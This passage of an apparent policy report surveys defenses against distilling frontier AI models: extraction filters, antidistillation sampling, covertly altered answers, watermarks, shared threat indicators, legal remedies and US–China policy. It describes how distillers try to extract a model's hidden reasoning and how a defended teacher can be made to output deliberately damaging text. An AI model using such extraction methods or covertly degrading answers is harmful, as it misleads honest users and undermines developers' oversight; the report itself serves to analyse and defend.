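The new system includes a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the same design for harmful requests. A program that uses little compute screens everything, and a slower, more accurate one examines only what the first one flags. It is acceptable for the first program to flag too much, because a flag leads to a second check rather than straight to a refusal.

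The filter reportedly flags fewer than 0.1% of honest requests, which is very good but can still mean many honest requests are blocked. Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests a day, 1% of them from distillers, and its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would block 900,000 distillation requests and 99,000 honest ones. If defenses then drove the distillers' share down to 0.1%, the same filter would block 90,000 distillation requests and 99,900 honest ones, so most of the requests it blocked would be honest.

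Anthropic also charges for requests blocked by filters this accurate, to make repeated attempts expensive. Honest customers also pay when the filter blocks their requests by mistake.

### Answers that teach a student less

Instead of withholding reasoning, a developer can change it so that it trains a student badly. The best-known method comes from Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Whenever the teacher chooses a token, the method uses a small stand-in for the unknown student to estimate how much each candidate would damage a student trained on it. It then makes the damaging candidates more likely. In simplified form:

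new score for w = ln p(w) + λ × h(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's normal probability for token w, h(w) is the estimated damage to the student, and λ sets the strength of the defense. The teacher converts the new scores back into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

In the earlier sentence about pouring milk, the teacher gives "jug" a probability of 0.7, "coffee" 0.2 and "sink" 0.1. If "coffee" has a damage score of 1 and the others have 0, setting λ to 1 changes the probabilities to 0.52, 0.40 and 0.07. Setting λ to 2 changes them to 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04, so the teacher usually writes "coffee". A stronger defense thus makes the teacher write more things it wouldn't otherwise have written.

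Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students of the two milder versions did almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher, and better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest version did lasting damage, because it made the teacher perform so badly. The researchers doubt that a company would accept even the 10% loss.

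The altered reasoning can also look strange. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and endless repetition, which a distiller could detect and delete. Its own method mainly changes the few sentences in a trace that most influence the final answer, so that the changes are harder to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes cases in which the defended teacher answered correctly but switched languages partway through its reasoning. A test of final answers alone would miss the harm to someone who wants to read the reasoning.

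*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to avoid that harm by rewriting the trace after the teacher has finished. Much of a trace is self-talk about the model's own progress. This gives a reader little information, but it strongly influences training because it is hard for a student model to predict. Rewritten traces can keep the useful steps and still make worse training data. This looks more practical than damaging the text, but a distiller can have another model expand the useful steps again.

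### Should developers secretly alter answers to suspects?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Altering only those answers spares other customers, so the developer can use a much stronger defense than it could apply to everyone.

But a strong defense is easy to notice. The agencies say that Chinese labs check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures. A lab could also send the same questions from a trusted account and compare the answers. Reinforcement learning might remove the effect of changes too small for these checks to catch, at least in subjects such as math, where a program can check the student's work.

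Altering an honest customer's answers by mistake would also be worse than blocking the customer by mistake. A customer who gets an error message can complain, but one who gets a slightly worse answer may act on it. A hospital that sends thousands of similar questions about drug interactions could look like a distiller. Researchers who evaluate models could unknowingly publish scores for an altered version. A developer could reduce these risks by altering only the reasoning, leaving the conclusions correct, and by having a person review an account before its answers are altered.

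The flaws could also reach people who never used the original model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models. If one of those models had learned subtle errors from an altered teacher model, American businesses would be running the flawed model too. Giving a distiller uninformative answers would therefore be safer than giving it wrong ones.

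### Watermarks can prove copying

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer adds to a model's text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favors one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the pattern by counting the favored tokens. A student model trained on the text learns a faint version of the same preference. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues detected this preference in an open-weight student when only 5% of its training text was watermarked.

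A developer can test a suspected student by having it write a lot of text. If 52% of 10,000 tokens come from the favored half, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the excess is 200 tokens. The standard deviation is 50 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

A watermark trace in the student model would be much better public evidence than the verbal habits and private logs that accusers rely on now. Like verbal habits, the trace wouldn't show how the lab got the text, though the developer might narrow this down by using a different watermark key for each group of suspicious accounts. A distiller can also weaken the trace by having another model rephrase the answers, and Javaheri and colleagues note that watermarks often don't survive that. The developer can find the trace only after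 the lab has trained the student.

### Sharing warnings between companies

A distiller who uses Claude, GPT and Gemini through several cloud platforms may not look suspicious to any single company. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud providers and aggregators to compare technical indicators, such as network addresses, payment records and repeated prompt templates. A template that looks harmless to one company becomes suspicious if another has just banned 500 accounts for using it.

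OpenAI told the Frontier Model Forum and similar groups about the July campaign and said other companies' models had the same flaw. Such a warning is probably easier to share than customer data, because it describes a method and doesn't identify anyone. It also needs to be sent quickly. Two months passed between the end of the campaign and OpenAI's public report on September 30, long enough for a distiller to try the method on other companies' models if the private warnings were slow.

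Sharing account data is riskier for customers. If one company wrongly identifies a startup as a front for a Chinese lab, the startup could lose access to every leading model. A shared list therefore needs a way to correct mistakes. The list also won't reveal a distiller who buys conversations from a reseller, unless the companies can find the reseller.

### What can the law reach?

A developer doesn't have to go to court to close an account that breaks its terms of use. Suing the company behind the account is harder. The developer has to prove who used the account, show that the company agreed to the terms, and estimate in money the harm from answers that the user paid for. A lab that bought transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. Even if the developer wins, it may not be able to collect the money in China. Alibaba is more exposed to a lawsuit than Moonshot because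 it has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States.

Copyright law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. American courts have held that a work needs a human author, so a model's answers may not be protected by copyright, and if they are, developers' terms generally give the rights to the customer. A developer that sued would also have to argue that training on someone else's text is infringement, while defending itself against authors who make the same argument about its own models. In June 2025 a judge ruled in one such case that Anthropic's training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, and Moonshot could cite that ruling in its own defense.

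Trade secret law offers developers more protection, because it covers information obtained by misrepresentation. Answers that a company sells to millions of customers aren't secret, and the law expressly allows reverse engineering. But in 2020 a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer might argue the same about millions of answers, and would have a stronger case over encrypted reasoning it had tried to keep private. No American court appears to have ruled on such a claim against a distiller.

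The main American law against computer misuse prohibits access "without authorization". In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that someone who is allowed to use a database doesn't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose, which helps a distiller with a valid account. A distiller who returns under a false name after a ban seems to have a weaker defense. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against a company that kept entering Facebook's systems after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. The case is clearer still against someone who uses stolen API keys or credit cards, because that is ordinary fraud. But OpenAI acknowledges that the operators in July didn't break its encryption or enter a database, so a prosecutor couldn't present their conduct as a typical break-in.

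Prosecutors can charge people in China but can't easily arrest them. They can more easily pursue resellers, payment companies and hosting services in the United States or allied countries. Those cases could raise the price of access to frontier models even if no Chinese lab ever appeared in court.

### What have Washington and Beijing done?

Kratsios's memorandum of April 2026 made distillation an official concern of the White House. The agencies' advisory followed in September, but neither document imposed a penalty. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that by mid-October the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation, and the government hadn't put any company on the Entity List over it. American companies need a license to export certain technology to organizations on that list.

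The Commerce Department added one of the accused labs, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), to the Entity List in January 2025, citing its alleged help to China's military. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Z.AI had nevertheless distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The listing may have made it harder for Z.AI to get chips, but it evidently didn't keep the company from using American models.

Congress has several proposals, which take different approaches:

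| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Act against foreign "model extraction attacks" | A House committee advanced it in April 2026 |
| Proposal by Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim | Impose sanctions over distillation | No sign of passage by early December |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have a federal agency write voluntary standards for preventing distillation | Two House members announced it in October |
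| Bill on open-source AI | Promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones | Advanced in Congress by September |

In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, along with Entity List restrictions on the labs involved. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

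The AI Cyber Defense Act is the mildest of the four. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that it concerns companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance on distillation attacks, after first defining them to exclude ordinary sharing among developers of open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the bill on open models, which is meant to help the US compete with Chinese developers and does not address distillation.

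The House committees' November report calls for sharing threat information and penalizing "illicit extraction". It also recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open models, which could reduce demand for distilled models without anyone having to prove which ones are distilled.

Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models. Beijing hasn't specified what it would do, but it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. China could also limit exports of rare earth metals, as it did during the 2025 trade dispute. Sanctions on Alibaba could therefore hurt American companies even if the sanctions stopped the distillation.

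### Does distillation strengthen the case for chip controls?

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for American limits on chip exports. In its view, much of the rapid progress by Chinese labs comes from copying, so that progress isn't evidence that the limits have failed or that the labs can do without American chips. Copying on a large scale also requires advanced chips, so limiting chips limits both distillation and the labs' own research. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company used distillation to argue for tighter controls again in July.

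Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues give this argument some support. Their best student models learned first from a teacher model and then by reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing power. A lab short of chips would gain less from the answers it had collected.

But distillation also reduces the number of chips a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. Fine-tuning on a few billion tokens takes little compute compared with pretraining, and American machines generate the answers. So a chip limit probably slows distillation less than it slows a lab's own research. Distillation makes chip controls less effective, but it doesn't make them useless or more necessary. Anthropic's conclusion also depends on how much of the progress comes from copying, which nobody outside the labs knows.

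Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, worries that China has chosen to stay 6 to 12 months behind and distill American models for 5% to 10% of the cost. That would be a good reason to protect the companies that pay for the research. But a lab that wants to stay that close would probably have to spend more than that, since it still has to pretrain a large model and run its own reinforcement learning.

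### What do critics of new restrictions say?

Many critics point out that American companies trained their models on other people's work without permission. This makes a legal remedy awkward, though it doesn't show that distillation is harmless. A rule against learning from someone else's text without consent would also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. A narrower rule against fraudulent accounts and evading bans would avoid this problem and would cover the conduct that the American companies have described in most detail.

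Narrow wording would also protect academics who distill commercial models for research. A law that punished any unauthorized use of outputs could make their work legally risky. The September advisory doesn't clearly separate authorized from unauthorized distillation. It lists gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, among those that Moonshot distilled, and governments would need better evidence than a list like this to justify a sanction.

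Restrictions on American models may also push customers toward Chinese ones. The five senators made this argument in August, after the government had forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline and taken 18 days to restore full access. They wrote that customers who can't predict whether a model will be available will make plans that don't depend on it. The share price of a Chinese lab on the Entity List roughly doubled after the shutdown. The senators also cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model after a break-in at the company.

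The letter was about government limits on access, but the identity checks and mistaken blocks that come with defenses against distillation could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The evidence is fairly weak, because a share price reflects what investors expect rather than what customers have done. The House committees examined companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash, and concluded that cost, the ability to customize and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. If they are right, a cheaper American open model would keep more customers than a guarantee of access to Fable.

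### Slowing copies or making them safer

Anthropic justifies its defenses partly by the danger of models that approach the frontier without proportionate safeguards. Most of the defenses affect only how soon such a model appears:

| Measure | Does it slow copying? | Does it make the copy safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts and checking identity | Yes, until distillers find other accounts | No |
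| Hiding reasoning | Yes, though less for labs that do reinforcement learning | No |
| Altering answers | Perhaps | No, and it may plant errors |
| Watermarks | Only by deterring labs that fear exposure | No |
| Sanctions and chip controls | Probably | No, and they may discourage cooperation |
| Blocking dangerous subjects in the teacher | Only for those subjects | Somewhat, by leaving gaps in what the student learns |
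| Refusal training and tests by the student's developer | No | Yes, until someone alters the weights |

Delaying a dangerous copy still gives defenders more time. Representative George Whitesides, the other sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, defends the bill by arguing that each month of delay is a month to build safeguards, though the delay only helps if someone uses it to build them.

Filters on dangerous subjects can help prevent both misuse and copying. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's September report in which Fable 5's cybersecurity filters reportedly stopped a rival from copying its hacking skills. Those filters inconvenience security professionals but don't affect most other customers. They also don't depend on identifying the user, so they apply equally to a distiller who fully conceals its identity.

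The company that trains a copy controls the measures most likely to make it safer. American developers could help by publishing good refusal examples and tests, which would reveal little about how to build a frontier model. Governments could test each important open model soon after release, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, and check every time whether the model refuses harmful requests. Large customers could ask for the results before adopting a model.
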